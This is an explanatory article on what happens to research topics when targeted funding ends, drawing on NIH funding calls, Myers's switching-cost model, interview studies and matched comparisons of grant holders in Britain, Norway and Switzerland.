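# What happens to research topics when targeted funding ends

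## How targeted research money works and how staying on a topic is measured

Governments and foundations pay for a large part of academic research through grants, each of which funds a described project for a fixed number of years. Sometimes the funder also picks the subject. It decides that human gut microbes or a neglected virus deserve more study, reserves a budget, and invites proposals on that subject only. When the budget runs out a few years later, do the researchers who took the money keep working on the subject or go back to what they did before?

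A funder's return depends on whether researchers stay on the topic after the money ends. Those who stay will look for other money for the topic and train students in it, so a few years of reserved funds may lead to decades of work. If they leave, the funder has paid for a batch of papers and will have to pay again for the next one. For some purposes the papers are enough. A health agency that needs a vaccine tested during an epidemic, for example, may not mind what the virologists do afterwards. But many programs aim at lasting change. From 2023 to 2025, the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) worked with Swiss, Norwegian and Danish funders on a project called *Research funding landscape analysis* to find out whether such programs achieve it. The institute had observed at the outset that little evidence existed either way.

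### Open money and money with a topic attached

A principal investigator is the researcher who holds a grant and is responsible for the project. Under open funding, also called response-mode or investigator-initiated funding, researchers propose their own topics. Under targeted funding, also called thematic or directed funding, the funder chooses the topic before researchers apply.

Much of the evidence comes from three US agencies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a group of 27 institutes and centers, is the government's main funder of biomedical research. Congress gave it $47.2 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Agarwal's *Data Show Dramatic Slowdown in NIH Grantmaking*. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), reports that $35.2 billion went out in about 56,600 grants.

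The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds most other fields of science and engineering, mainly through grants to universities. It runs targeted competitions alongside its open ones. Under its *Understanding the Rules of Life* call on microbiomes, for example, a project could receive up to $3 million over a maximum of five years.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Defense Department, pays for risky technology that might serve the military. Its program managers, who usually stay only a few years, choose the problems, and their programs have planned end dates.

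Most research applications to NIH are investigator-initiated, according to the agency's *Types of Notices of Funding Opportunities (NOFOs)*. Applicants submit them under a "parent announcement", a broad standing notice that names no topic, and NIH generally reviews them in three cycles a year. The standard grant is the R01, which usually lasts four to five years and which the holder can apply to renew. To target money at a topic, NIH can issue a request for applications (RFA), which is a single competition on a well-defined topic. The RFA states how much money NIH has set aside and how many awards it expects to make, and the institute that issued it usually convenes a review panel for that competition alone.

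NIH issued one such call, *Development of New Technologies Needed for Studying the Human Microbiome (R01)*, in July 2009. The agency wanted better tools for isolating single strains of microbes from the human body, so that geneticists could sequence each strain's whole genome. Applicants had two months to apply. The $2 million budget was shared with a parallel call for smaller exploratory grants. NIH expected to make two to four R01 awards of up to three years and two to six of the smaller awards. An engineer who sorted tumor cells on microchips could have applied by proposing to sort gut bacteria. To keep working on tumors, the same engineer would have applied through the open route and competed against proposals on other subjects.

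A call is targeted when it has a reserved budget. NIH also publishes program announcements, which name a topic of interest but mostly have no money set aside, and it treats the resulting applications as investigator-initiated. In January 2026, NIH moved further from the RFA model with *Advancing Microbiome Science Through Multidisciplinary Mechanistic Investigations of the Human Microbiome* (2026), a "highlighted topic" that encourages microbiome research but reserves no money for it and directs applicants to the parent announcements.

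That notice is part of a wider move away from specific calls. NIH had more than 800 active funding notices of all types at the start of 2025 and fewer than 500 at the end, according to Lorsch (2026) in *NIH’s Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape*. Lorsch, who directs NIH's outside grantmaking, argues that researchers do better science when they don't have to change their ideas to fit a narrow notice. But Agarwal reports that an NIH official feared fewer calls would widen the gaps in understudied areas such as rare diseases.

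NIH staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they write RFAs to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants, and that requests from Congress also play a part. Researchers have generally not chosen to work in these areas, so an RFA has to draw them away from work they prefer. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that getting researchers to change direction even slightly takes a great deal of money.

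### What ends, and what may last

"The end of funding" can mean that one researcher's grant expires. NIH's *Human Microbiome Project Awards Funds for Technology Development* (2008) lists the first round of microbiome awards, including about $1.6 million over three years to David Relman of Stanford for a device to study the genomes of single bacterial cells, and $410,000 over two years to Eugene Chang of the University of Chicago. When such a grant runs out, its holder may win a renewal, find open funding for the same topic, or fall into a funding gap, the period between one grant and the next. Myers notes that winners of RFAs can apply for continued funding just as holders of open grants can. A researcher who is still on the topic two years after the first grant may therefore still have NIH funding for it.

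A whole program can also close. NIH launched the Human Microbiome Project in 2007 as a five-year effort. The project has since left the Common Fund, the NIH-wide budget that paid for it, and NIH Common Fund's *Funding Opportunities* page is now an archive with no current calls. After such a closure, researchers can no longer enter the field with a new grant from the program, although individual NIH institutes can still fund microbiome work.

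An agency's budget can also stop growing, which affects everyone who depends on it, whatever their topic, and makes lost money harder to replace. Grants can become scarcer even when an agency spends its full budget. NIH spent all its money for outside research in fiscal 2025 and 2026, yet AAMC counted about 56,600 grants in 2026, down from roughly 64,000 in 2024, in part because NIH paid for more projects several years in advance. Of two researchers equally committed to a topic, one may have to leave it because their grant expired in a year when money was scarce. Findings about expiring grants therefore cannot be assumed to apply to closed programs or tight budgets.

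Persistence, in the strict sense, means that the funded researchers keep working on the targeted topic after the money ends. Reversion means that they move back toward what they studied before the grant. But a funder may care more about the topic's total output, which can grow even if every original grant holder leaves, provided newcomers replace them. For example, NIH was still interested enough in microbiome research in 2026 to give it a highlighted topic, but that doesn't show whether the winners of the nine technology and software grants of 2008 stayed on the topic.

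Organizations can also persist after targeted funding ends. The Human Microbiome Project spent about $9.9 million over five years on a data center at the University of Maryland. Such a center might outlive its program by serving another field, even if its work on the original topic has stopped.

### Two yardsticks for a change of topic

Whether someone has stayed on a topic depends on how broadly the topic is defined. In *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives*, a dissertation on research funding, Madsen (2021) treats disciplines, fields, specialties and topics as loose constructs that run from broad to narrow. For example, someone who won a grant to isolate gut bacteria and now studies soil bacteria has stayed in microbiology but left human microbiome research.

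Partly for this reason, many analysts use a topic similarity score in place of a yes or no. Myers used a formula that Lin and Wilbur published in 2007 and that the National Library of Medicine adopted for finding related papers in its database. For two documents *a* and *b*:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σⱼ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = *λ*(*j*, *x*) × √(1 / *f*(*j*))

Here *j* runs over all possible topics, *f*(*j*) is how often topic *j* occurs in the literature as a whole, and *λ*(*j*, *x*) rises with the number of times it occurs in document *x*. Two documents score high when the same rare topics occur often in both, while sharing a widespread topic such as DNA adds little.

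Researchers can also compare biomedical texts by their index terms, the subject labels that librarians and software attach to them, though these terms contain some noise. When Myers ran a microbiome funding call through the library's indexing software, the results included "Microbiota", "Metagenomics" and "Cell Separation", but also "Goals", "Bias" and "Industrial Development".

An analyst can use a similarity score to measure how closely a researcher's papers match the text of the RFA. The score can also measure how much the researcher's new papers, or the new application, differ from their earlier papers.

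The two measures can give different results. Suppose the engineer with the tumor-sorting chips wins a microbiome grant, adapts the chips to gut bacteria and, when the grant ends, uses them on plant cells. Comparing her work with what she did before the grant shows a lasting change of direction, even though she has left the call's topic. Now suppose a microbiologist had been growing gut bacteria for ten years before the call and continues for ten years after it. He scores high on closeness throughout, so a simple count would list him among those who stayed, although the grant didn't change his topic.

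Myers plotted two scores against each other for scientists who applied to RFAs. "Distance-needed" compared the call with a scientist's earlier papers, and "distance-traveled" compared the scientist's actual application with those same papers. The points did not lie on the 45-degree line expected if the scores were interchangeable. The relation was roughly logarithmic, so results on one score do not translate directly into results on the other. A rise in distance-needed from 5 to 10 went with the same increase in distance-traveled as a rise from 10 to 20.

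The scores also have no natural unit, so it is hard to picture what a "small" shift means. Much of what they measure is movement within a specialty. In an example from Myers that starts with a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, typical next projects, within one standard deviation of the average, included a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

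### Comparing with researchers who did not get the money

Individual researchers and whole fields change topics even without a targeted funding call. When sequencing gets cheaper, for example, people who never saw a call for microbiome research start to study microbes. An analyst who follows only the grant holders will attribute all such changes to the grant.

The usual remedy is a matched comparison, which pairs each funded researcher with someone who did not receive that funding but is similar in, for example, field, seniority, publication record and earlier topics. Madsen and Nielsen's *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions* applied statistical matching to 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience, some with thematic grants and some with response-mode ones. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for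 societal challenges* describes a larger set of grants from Swiss, Norwegian and Danish funders, with over 10,000 from 100 targeted programs and over 80,000 from 70 non-targeted ones.

In both cases the comparison group also had grants, so the comparison can show what targeted money does that open money does not, but not what would have happened without a grant. Analysts also cannot match researchers on characteristics missing from the records. For example, the people who answered the call may already have been planning to move toward its topic.

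Analysts then usually calculate a difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the comparison group from the change in the funded group over the same period. The figures below are invented and show similarity to the text of a funding call on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Before the grant | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded researchers | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Comparison group | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
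| Change in funded group since "before" | | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Change in comparison group since "before" | | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Estimated effect of the grant | | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The grant's own effect was 0.10 while it ran and 0.01 after it ended, so 10% persisted. These figures are lower than those in the first row, 0.12 during the grant and 0.04 afterwards, because the comparison group also drifted toward the topic, by 0.03, without targeted money. Using the first row alone would give the mistaken result that a third of the shift lasted.

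That 10% is a share of the average shift in topic, not a share of researchers. The same average could result from one researcher in ten staying fully on the new topic while the other nine returned to their old ones, or from all ten keeping a tenth of the change. A funder hoping to found a field would much prefer the first case.

The percentage is also sensitive to small errors because it divides one small number by another. If the comparison group had finished at 0.42, persistence would have been 20%; at 0.44, it would have been zero. Real scores in many samples have errors at least that large, so the two effects deserve more attention than their ratio.

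This comparison assumes that, without the grant, the funded researchers would have drifted just as the comparison group did. A successful program can distort the comparison. If its grant holders publish a good tool and researchers in the comparison group take it up, the program has caused part of that group's 0.03, and subtracting that part understates the program's effect. RoRI planned to look for such spillovers in other funding programs and in national trends.

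The choice of dates can instead inflate the estimate of persistence. Papers often appear a year or more after the research is done, so an analyst who starts the "after" period on the day the grant expires will count some of the work it funded as persistence.

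## Why researchers might stay on a topic or go back: models and interviews

If even a small change of direction is expensive, as Myers found, researchers who have moved to a topic have a reason to stay, because leaving should be expensive too. This could make the effects of targeted funding last. But the expense also gives researchers a reason to move as little as possible in the first place. They may keep the old laboratory running beside the new project, or describe work they were already doing in the funder's terms. Researchers who have done either can go back at almost no expense.

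### The choice to enter and the choice to return

In Myers's model, a scientist who sees an RFA compares the money she can expect from it with the cost of entering. The expected money depends on the call's budget and the number of rivals, and the cost depends on how far the call lies from her earlier work. She can also apply through the open route, where she need not change topic at all. In simplified form, she answers the call if

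*p*(call) × *G*(call) − *C* > *p*(open) × *G*(open)

where *p* is her chance of winning, *G* is the size of the grant, and *C* is the switching cost, meaning what she gives up in time, equipment, skill and reputation by changing topic.

In an example with invented figures, the engineer who sorts tumor cells on microchips has a 20% chance of winning $1.5 million through the open route, which is worth $300,000 on average. A microbiome call offers the same sum at odds of 40%, worth $600,000 on average. She will apply to the call if adapting her work to gut bacteria costs her less than the $300,000 difference.

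Part of that cost is equipment, and Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000. The parts that come from specialized knowledge, a taste for certain questions, or the influence of colleagues are harder to put a figure on. He also cites work by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, who found that scientists from neighboring fields moved into a field after the untimely death of one of its researchers. This suggests that the presence of established researchers may be part of what keeps newcomers out.

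The model ends with the application, but the same reasoning can apply when the grant ends. The engineer then compares the two topics as they will be without the targeted funding. She goes back to tumors if the old topic's advantage over the coming years outweighs the effort of returning. The old topic will often have some advantage, because NIH writes RFAs for areas that researchers have tended not to choose.

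Suppose the advantage is worth $200,000 to her. Returning might cost $300,000 if she has sold her old equipment, lost the staff who knew the tumor work and fallen behind on the literature, so she will stay with bacteria. Economists call it hysteresis when a temporary payment has a lasting effect because undoing the change would cost too much. If it is common, the researchers who moved farthest should be the most likely to stay, and their papers should remain about as close to the call as they were during the grant.

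If she instead kept her old chips and left one student on the tumor project, returning might cost $20,000, and she would go back soon after the grant ends. She should keep publishing tumor papers during the grant, and their number should rise again within a few years after it ends.

Researchers who relabel their work, describing existing research in a call's terms, face a switching cost close to zero. Their applications are closer to the call's topic, but their papers barely change, so there is little to reverse afterwards. An analyst will therefore find a change of topic when comparing applications with earlier papers, but not when comparing later papers with earlier ones.

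If other funders now support gut bacteria more generously than tumors, the engineer has no reason to go back to tumors, however easy that would be. She may well leave gut bacteria when this replacement money ends. An analyst could not tell this from hysteresis using her papers alone, and would also need her later grant records.

### How much money it takes to change a topic

In his 2020 article, Myers estimated the entry side of this model from NIH records. He paired potential applicants with RFAs, which produced 20.2 million pairs, and recorded whether each scientist had applied to each RFA. The average chance of applying was about 5.5 in 10,000, or roughly 11,000 applications. For each pair, he scored how similar the RFA's topic was to the scientist's earlier papers, then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the RFA's budget.

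A larger budget attracts more applicants, but scientists who expect a crowd may stay away, so an estimate that ignores competition can understate how much the money encourages them to apply. Myers knew how many people applied but not how many rivals each scientist had expected. He therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the features of the call and the scientist's similarity to it, then added up everyone else's chances to estimate how many rivals that scientist would expect. This method assumes that one scientist's closeness to a topic affects other people's decisions only by increasing the competition. When he included expected rivals in the model, the estimated effect of a larger budget on scientists' decisions to apply rose by about 70%.

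Similarity still mattered far more than the budget. A rise of one standard deviation in the budget added about 4 applications per 10,000 pairs, while the same rise in similarity added about 17. The standard deviation measures spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average. When Myers scored similarity on a scientist's closest paper, the median paper or the average of all papers, it had between three and six times the effect of the budget.

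Most of the effect comes from scientists whose work was already very similar to the topic of the call. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Those who answer a call are therefore mostly scientists who barely have to change topic. If they are still on the topic five years later, they may just have continued their earlier work.

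One standard deviation in similarity is a small difference in Myers's Zika example. The next project of average similarity is the vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The dengue trial is one standard deviation closer to the Zika work, although both are vaccine projects in the same animal. The method for tracking genetic changes is one standard deviation further away. Myers estimates that the researcher would be indifferent between the dengue trial at the current level of funding and the HIV-relative vaccine with four times the expected NIH funding.

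"In expectation" means that the multiple applies to the size of the grant times the chance of winning it. In principle, a funder could reach that multiple by raising an applicant's chance from 10% to 40%, without making the grant larger.

The abstract of the 2018 working paper gave the same fourfold figure and also expressed it as an extra $1 million per year, an amount the 2020 abstract leaves out. If an extra $1 million quadruples a grant, the original grant must be about $330,000 a year, which is not far from the $399,000 average first-year cost of the awards Myers examined. An applicant with a one-in-five chance of winning would expect only $200,000 of that extra million. Myers's view of whether targeting is worth the cost changed more between the two versions. In 2018, he found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar. By 2020, he thought the additional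 costs of targeted research might be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue the grants.

Myers also approached switching costs from the funder's side. If scientists could change topics without any burden, they would apply to any call that offered higher expected funding until the advantage disappeared. A lasting advantage must therefore compensate applicants for something, such as the work of changing topic. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary of the working paper, puts this premium at about 65% and describes it as a larger award. That is hard to reconcile with the appendix to the 2020 article, where first-year RFA awards were only about 9% larger than open ones, or 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Most of a 65% premium would have to come from something other than award size, perhaps better odds of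 winning. Dinerstein does say that RFAs often draw less competition, and that scientists wanted about $80,000 more in award money for each additional competitor.

A premium might also compensate scientists for a drawback of RFAs unrelated to topic. Myers acknowledges that this method would then mismeasure how readily money changes the direction of science. The estimates from individual decisions to apply are less affected because they compare scientists at different distances from the same call.

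Neither method measures how hard it is for researchers to return to their old topic. Myers's figures show that entering a new topic is hard for researchers whose earlier work was far from it, which is a precondition for hysteresis. Whether returning is equally hard depends on what happens to their old skills and equipment during the grant.

### What happens to old skills

Changing topics still puts researchers at a disadvantage after they receive a grant. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) reports that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their previous work. This penalty appears almost everywhere in science and patenting, and it has grown over the past five decades. Larger moves are also associated with lower publication success. The penalty persisted even when outside shocks prompted the move, as when researchers turned to COVID-19.

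This is mostly bad news for a funder. A grant holder who has changed topic will, on average, have weaker papers to show when applying for the next grant on the new topic, which makes the old topic look better by comparison. The penalty would favor staying on the new topic only if returning to the old one counted as another big move, with the same loss of impact.

Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, gives a reason to think that publishing on other topics does not reduce a researcher's knowledge of a topic or reputation in it. In Alnor's example, a professor with 25 papers on heart transplantation and 25 on other topics is less specialized than a postdoc whose only five papers are all on heart transplantation, but knows the topic better and is better known in the field. Across nearly a million biomedical publications, a team's accumulated experience in a topic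 was more strongly associated with high citation counts than its degree of specialization.

Returning to an old topic should be easy if experience is what counts and working elsewhere does not erase it. Alnor's measure assumes that experience lasts, because it adds up a team's past papers and gives old ones the same weight as new ones. The result therefore cannot show how fast skills fade. A list of publications also does not show whether the laboratory still has the machine, or the technician who knew how to run it.

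Alnor's review of earlier research also includes a finding that is hard to reconcile with a universal pivot penalty. Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues divided the careers of biomedical researchers into three-year windows. Citations rose when researchers specialized within a window, but also when they changed topics between windows. One possible reason is that researchers who choose when to move can wait until a project is finished and the next one is promising, whereas those responding to an RFA may have two months.

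Collaborators can make it easier to change topics. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) models how high-energy physicists shift their attention between research areas. The effort of learning a new area shaped those shifts, and a researcher's network of collaborators mattered more the further the new area lay from the old specialty. This suggests that collaboration can make a topic easier to enter under a targeted grant and easier to leave afterward. If the engineer enters microbiome research by teaming up with a microbiologist, she never has to learn to grow gut bacteria. When the grant ends and the microbiologist moves on, the engineer loses most of what tied her to the topic.

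The model of entry and return also treats a researcher as either in or out of a topic, but most laboratories run several projects at once. *Incentivizing effort allocation through resource allocation* formally models a scientist who divides a fixed amount of effort among projects according to how much effort it takes to secure resources for each. A targeted call makes funding for one project easier to get, and when the call closes, that funding becomes harder to get again. If scientists work this way, the topic's share of the laboratory's work should grow and then shrink, without anyone deciding at a single moment to leave.

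### What researchers say about following the money

Interviews offer some evidence of whether scientists think in these terms. Coburn, a research fellow at RoRI, reports in *Why researchers change direction* on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers at institutions in several countries. Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen (2022), in *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, interviewed ten biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen in the fall of 2016. Five worked in an ordinary university department where research money had dwindled, and five worked at two well-equipped research centers that depended mainly on ten-year grants from a private foundation linked to a drug company.

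Samples this small can show that some researchers do something, and why, but not how common it is. If nobody in a random sample of ten mentions a practice, up to about a quarter of the population could still follow it, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 21, the figure is about 13%. These samples were also not random. Kladakis and colleagues call Copenhagen an extreme case, and say they could not judge whether the department's scientists lacked money because funders' priorities had changed or because other people did better research. Neither set of interviews followed researchers past the end of a targeted grant, so they can help explain why researchers stay on a topic or leave it, but can't be used to estimate how many do.

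Relabeling came up in both Copenhagen groups. Scientists told Kladakis and colleagues that they now had to frame their research to suit funders more than they used to. One said, "you probably have to twist things a bit more." A scientist at one of the centers said that a group with preliminary data for ten projects will submit the one that best fits the call, even when its members would rather work on another that is too basic to interest the funder. The group hasn't misdescribed its work, and the funder gets real research on its topic. But the group had already started that research, and after the grant it can take another of the ten projects to a different funder without having to learn anything new.

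Scientists can relabel their projects only so far. If they could make any project fit any call, the distance between their work and the call would hardly affect whether they applied, but in Myers's data it mattered much more than money. Relabeling is probably most common among researchers already close to the topic, who are also the most likely to apply.

One way to look for relabeling on a larger scale is to compare what funded projects promise with what they publish. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) makes this comparison for European Union and NIH health research programs. The programs clearly changed the content of funded projects, but had a more moderate effect on the resulting papers. Relabeling would produce that pattern, but so would the paper's own explanation, that the way health knowledge is produced limits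 how far a funder can redirect it.

Researchers may also change their plans in good faith. Coburn found that research often changes direction between the award of a grant and the publication of results. Almost all her interviewees mentioned chance discoveries, and several mentioned failures that had turned out to be useful. Sometimes an institution demanded the change, as when malaria researchers had to switch to COVID-19. Their freedom to change direction depended largely on the funder's attitude. One researcher compared some funders to trains, which can only reach the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. A researcher with a flexible grant may end it on a topic that is neither the funder's nor the old one. Treating the decision as a choice between those two topics leaves out this outcome.

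The Copenhagen department offers partial evidence that researchers keep an old line of work going beside a new one. Its scientists told Kladakis and colleagues that they were joining one another's projects and switching topics more often than before, in the hope that something would win a grant. Earlier studies cited in the article describe researchers who seek money from several funders at once and mix funding schemes. Someone with three or four lines of work can drop one when its money ends and keep the laboratory open. But the department's scientists were diversifying because they were short of money, and winners of large targeted grants may behave differently.

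The Danish study is more informative about replacement money. Kladakis and colleagues use an analysis of nearly 20,000 grants from 15 funders to show that public and private funders largely favored the same few areas, and that among diseases diabetes received a disproportionate share. The department's scientists said that research on kidneys and high blood pressure attracted little money. In such a system, a researcher who enters diabetes research on one foundation's grant can turn to several other funders when it ends, but one who enters kidney research on a similar grant has fewer options, however attached they have become to the topic.

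Success on a topic can also help researchers win the next grant. A center scientist said that reviewers look at an applicant's record, so a group that publishes well finds it easier to win money and then publishes more. If a targeted grant starts this cycle, its holder has a reason to stay on the topic besides loyalty or equipment already bought. The department's scientists described the opposite cycle, in which a lack of money led to fewer experiments, fewer papers and then even less money.

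The sociologists Jochen Gläser and Grit Laudel have long studied how researchers adapt to funders. Kladakis and colleagues cite their work on how the prospect of winning money can influence which problems scientists choose, and discuss Laudel's 2006 findings alongside remarks by center scientists who chose safer projects to keep publishing. Kladakis and colleagues also use the idea of "protected space", which Gläser and Laudel developed with Richard Whitley to describe scientists' room to set their own research goals without funding worries determining them. Many of Coburn's interviewees who had changed direction said that some form of protected space had made it possible. A funder that wants researchers to take up a new topic thus has a reason to give them secure, flexible money, though the same freedom would let them leave the topic again.

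Even at the Copenhagen centers, secure funding did not give everyone freedom in their research. One scientist said they could do "more or less everything that I want", but a group leader regretted having to do short-sighted research because the time horizon was too short for anything risky. Kladakis and colleagues did only five interviews across two centers, so they cannot say which experience was typical.

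A much larger survey suggests that job security matters more than grant design. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at about 150 major US research institutions to imagine receiving a grant of randomly chosen size and length. The professors picked from a list of ways the grant might change their work, including riskier projects, faster work and projects less related to their current ones. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Surprisingly, smaller grants made professors lean toward exploring, and larger ones toward expanding what they already did.

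These effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% altered the chance that a professor would pick a given strategy by one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up about $50,000 to have a grant last one year longer, and valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in time. The hypothetical grants could pay for any research, so the survey does not directly test how professors respond to money tied to a topic. Still, it gives little reason to expect that adding a year to a targeted grant would by itself lead many holders to rebuild their laboratories around the topic. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably matters more by influencing who applies than by changing what the winners do.

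Whether researchers without tenure stay on a topic or go back may depend on their next job. Coburn argues that funders should offer longer-term stability so that worries about making a living do not outweigh the wish to pursue a new line of research or address a social need. In the Copenhagen department, tenured researchers who ran out of research money could keep their positions by teaching more. A scientist who does so after a targeted grant ends leaves the funder's topic without going back to the old one.

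## Grant holders' topics before, during and after the grant

Madsen and Nielsen (2024) used publication records to track the topics British researchers studied before, during and after 10,475 grants. Holders of thematic grants changed their research focus more than comparable researchers with response-mode grants did, and both groups moved back toward their earlier interests when the money ended. The detailed figures below come from the 2021 manuscript in Madsen's dissertation, which has the same sample size and main findings as the published article.

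### Thematic and response-mode grants in Britain

The grants came from two public funders that together spend about £1.3 billion a year. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) pays for research in fields such as physics and engineering, while bioscience falls to the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC). Only 900 of the 10,475 grants were thematic. The EPSRC recorded which grants it had made in targeted mode. For the BBSRC, Madsen and Nielsen counted a grant as thematic if it addressed one of the council's strategic priorities, such as antimicrobial resistance. BBSRC reviewers took those priorities into account but otherwise judged all proposals by the same criteria. Some of the BBSRC's thematic grants were therefore closer to open funding with a policy label than to an RFA with its own budget, which would tend to shrink any difference between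 the two groups.

Madsen and Nielsen sorted each researcher's papers into three groups. "Before" papers came out before the grant began, "during" papers were reported to the funder as results of the grant, and "after" papers came out once the grant had expired and were not among its reported results. Publication delay can make topics seem more persistent than they are, but this sorting avoids much of that problem because a late paper counts as "during" if the researcher reported it.

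They then placed the papers on a map of science from Leiden University, which uses citations to group 20 million publications into 868 topics. For each period, they calculated the share of a researcher's papers on each topic, and compared two periods with a score called cosine similarity:

S(*P*, *Q*) = Σᵢ *P*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ / (√Σᵢ*P*ᵢ² × √Σᵢ*Q*ᵢ²)

*P*ᵢ is the share of papers on topic *i* in one period and *Q*ᵢ is the share in the other. The score is 1 if the periods have the same mix of topics and 0 if they have no topic in common.

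| Periods compared | Thematic grants, average | Response-mode grants, average | Difference after matching (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during | 0.57 | 0.66 | −0.084 (−0.111 to −0.058) |
| Before and after | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.021 (−0.041 to −0.002) |
| During and after | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.037 (−0.063 to −0.012) |

Thematic grants moved their holders' papers further from their earlier work, by 0.084 in the matched sample. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions. After the grants, the gap was 0.021, so about a quarter of the extra shift remained. That share is very uncertain, because even if the 0.084 were exactly right, the interval around the 0.021 would allow anything from 2% to about half.

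Other versions of the analysis gave similar results. In a statistical model designed for scores that pile up at exactly 0 or 1, the gap was 0.055 during the grant and 0.015 afterwards, and the interval around the later figure included zero. With a finer map of 3,972 topics, the averages before matching differed by 0.08 during the grant and 0.01 afterwards. In the 72 versions Madsen and Nielsen ran, many estimates for the later period were close to zero. In the manuscript, they called the longer-term effects negligible. The 2024 abstract refers to an "ambiguous link" between thematic funding and researchers' orientations.

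The matched sample contained 5,184 grants. Madsen and Nielsen matched on citations, number of earlier papers, years since the first paper, main discipline, and the size, type and source of the grant. They did not match on how often a researcher had changed topic before, so thematic grants may have attracted people who change topic more often. The groups also remained quite different after matching. The imbalance between them fell only from 0.975 to 0.915, on a scale from 0 (identical groups) to 1 (no overlap), though this measure tends to be high when it combines many characteristics.

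Partly because of Myers's work, Madsen and Nielsen chose to start their statistical analysis from the skeptical assumption that the two groups would not differ. The British estimates are therefore not fully independent of the American ones. But the assumption can't have mattered much, since the matched difference of 0.084 is close to the raw difference of 0.09.

### How much of the return is real

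The response-mode researchers had proposed their own topics, yet they too seemed to move away from their earlier work during the grant and return to it afterwards. The average similarity to their earlier papers was 0.66 for papers from the grant and 0.75 for later papers. Part of this pattern probably comes from how Madsen and Nielsen defined the "during" papers.

Grant holders can appear to change direction and return even when their work has not changed. For example, a chemist who has always divided her papers equally between batteries and catalysts might win an open grant for batteries and carry on as before. She reports only her battery papers to the funder, so the similarity between those papers and her earlier work is 0.71. Her papers from after the grant cover both subjects, so the score rises to 1.

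The British data show a sign of this effect. Madsen and Nielsen also calculated the Rao–Stirling index, a measure of diversity that rises when a researcher works on more topics, divides papers more evenly among them, or works on topics that are further apart. The index fell during both kinds of grant and recovered afterwards, going from 0.0052 to 0.0036 to 0.0053 for thematic grants and from 0.0054 to 0.0034 to 0.0053 for response-mode grants. Madsen and Nielsen considered the dip unsurprising, given the limited scope of a single grant. But a narrow set of papers also tends to score low on similarity to a broader career, so the overall size of the "return" in either group is not a good measure of how many researchers changed topics.

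The difference between the groups is more informative, because this distortion affects both, though perhaps not equally. If researchers tend to treat thematic grants as side projects and response-mode grants as their main work, the thematic papers will look more unusual even when neither group has changed its overall direction.

The before-and-after comparison can also err in the other direction, by hiding that a researcher has kept the funder's topic as a sideline. Suppose a researcher has published only on tumors, wins a grant to study gut bacteria, and afterwards devotes a tenth of her papers to bacteria. The similarity of her later papers to her earlier ones is 0.99, so she seems to have gone back almost completely. But their similarity to the papers from the grant is 0.11, up from 0 for her earlier papers. If she devotes a fifth of her papers to bacteria, the two scores are 0.97 and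 0.24.

The comparison of "during" and "after" papers in the table therefore deserves more attention. The distance between grant holders' earlier papers and those they wrote under the grant was 0.084 greater for thematic grants than for response-mode grants. For papers written after the grant, the difference was 0.037, less than half of that. This suggests that thematic grant holders took some of the new subject into their later work.

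This is a rough calculation from published averages, without a margin of error for the change. Any grant papers that researchers failed to report would also contribute to the change, because Madsen and Nielsen would have counted them as later work. The result agrees with their own interpretation that both kinds of grant holder went on to combine topics from the grant with earlier interests. But they found no sign that thematic funding made researchers' later work more diverse than response-mode funding did.

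The "after" group had no fixed end date, so the length of the follow-up varied. The topic map covered publications from 2000 to 2017, which means a researcher whose grant ended in 2014 could be followed for about three years. Madsen and Nielsen did not separate researchers who had found new money for the topic from those who had not. Some grant holders also led several funded projects at once, which makes it harder to connect a change of topic with any single grant.

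### Whole careers in Norway and Switzerland

RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* (2026) compared holders of targeted and non-targeted grants from the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation. It covered everything these researchers published, which avoided the problem of narrow grant papers. It found "no clear evidence" that targeted funding led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic. Researchers' interests shifted gradually, and by similar amounts, under both kinds of funding.

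The papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the difference faded when RoRI included the rest of the researchers' work. This fits the British findings fairly well. In both cases, the papers from targeted grants stood out, but the researchers' longer-term direction differed little from that of other grant holders. The whole-career comparison also suggests that many of these researchers probably had little need to return to their usual subjects, because they had kept publishing on them during the grant. This is consistent with the example of the engineer who kept her tumor chips and left a student on the old project.

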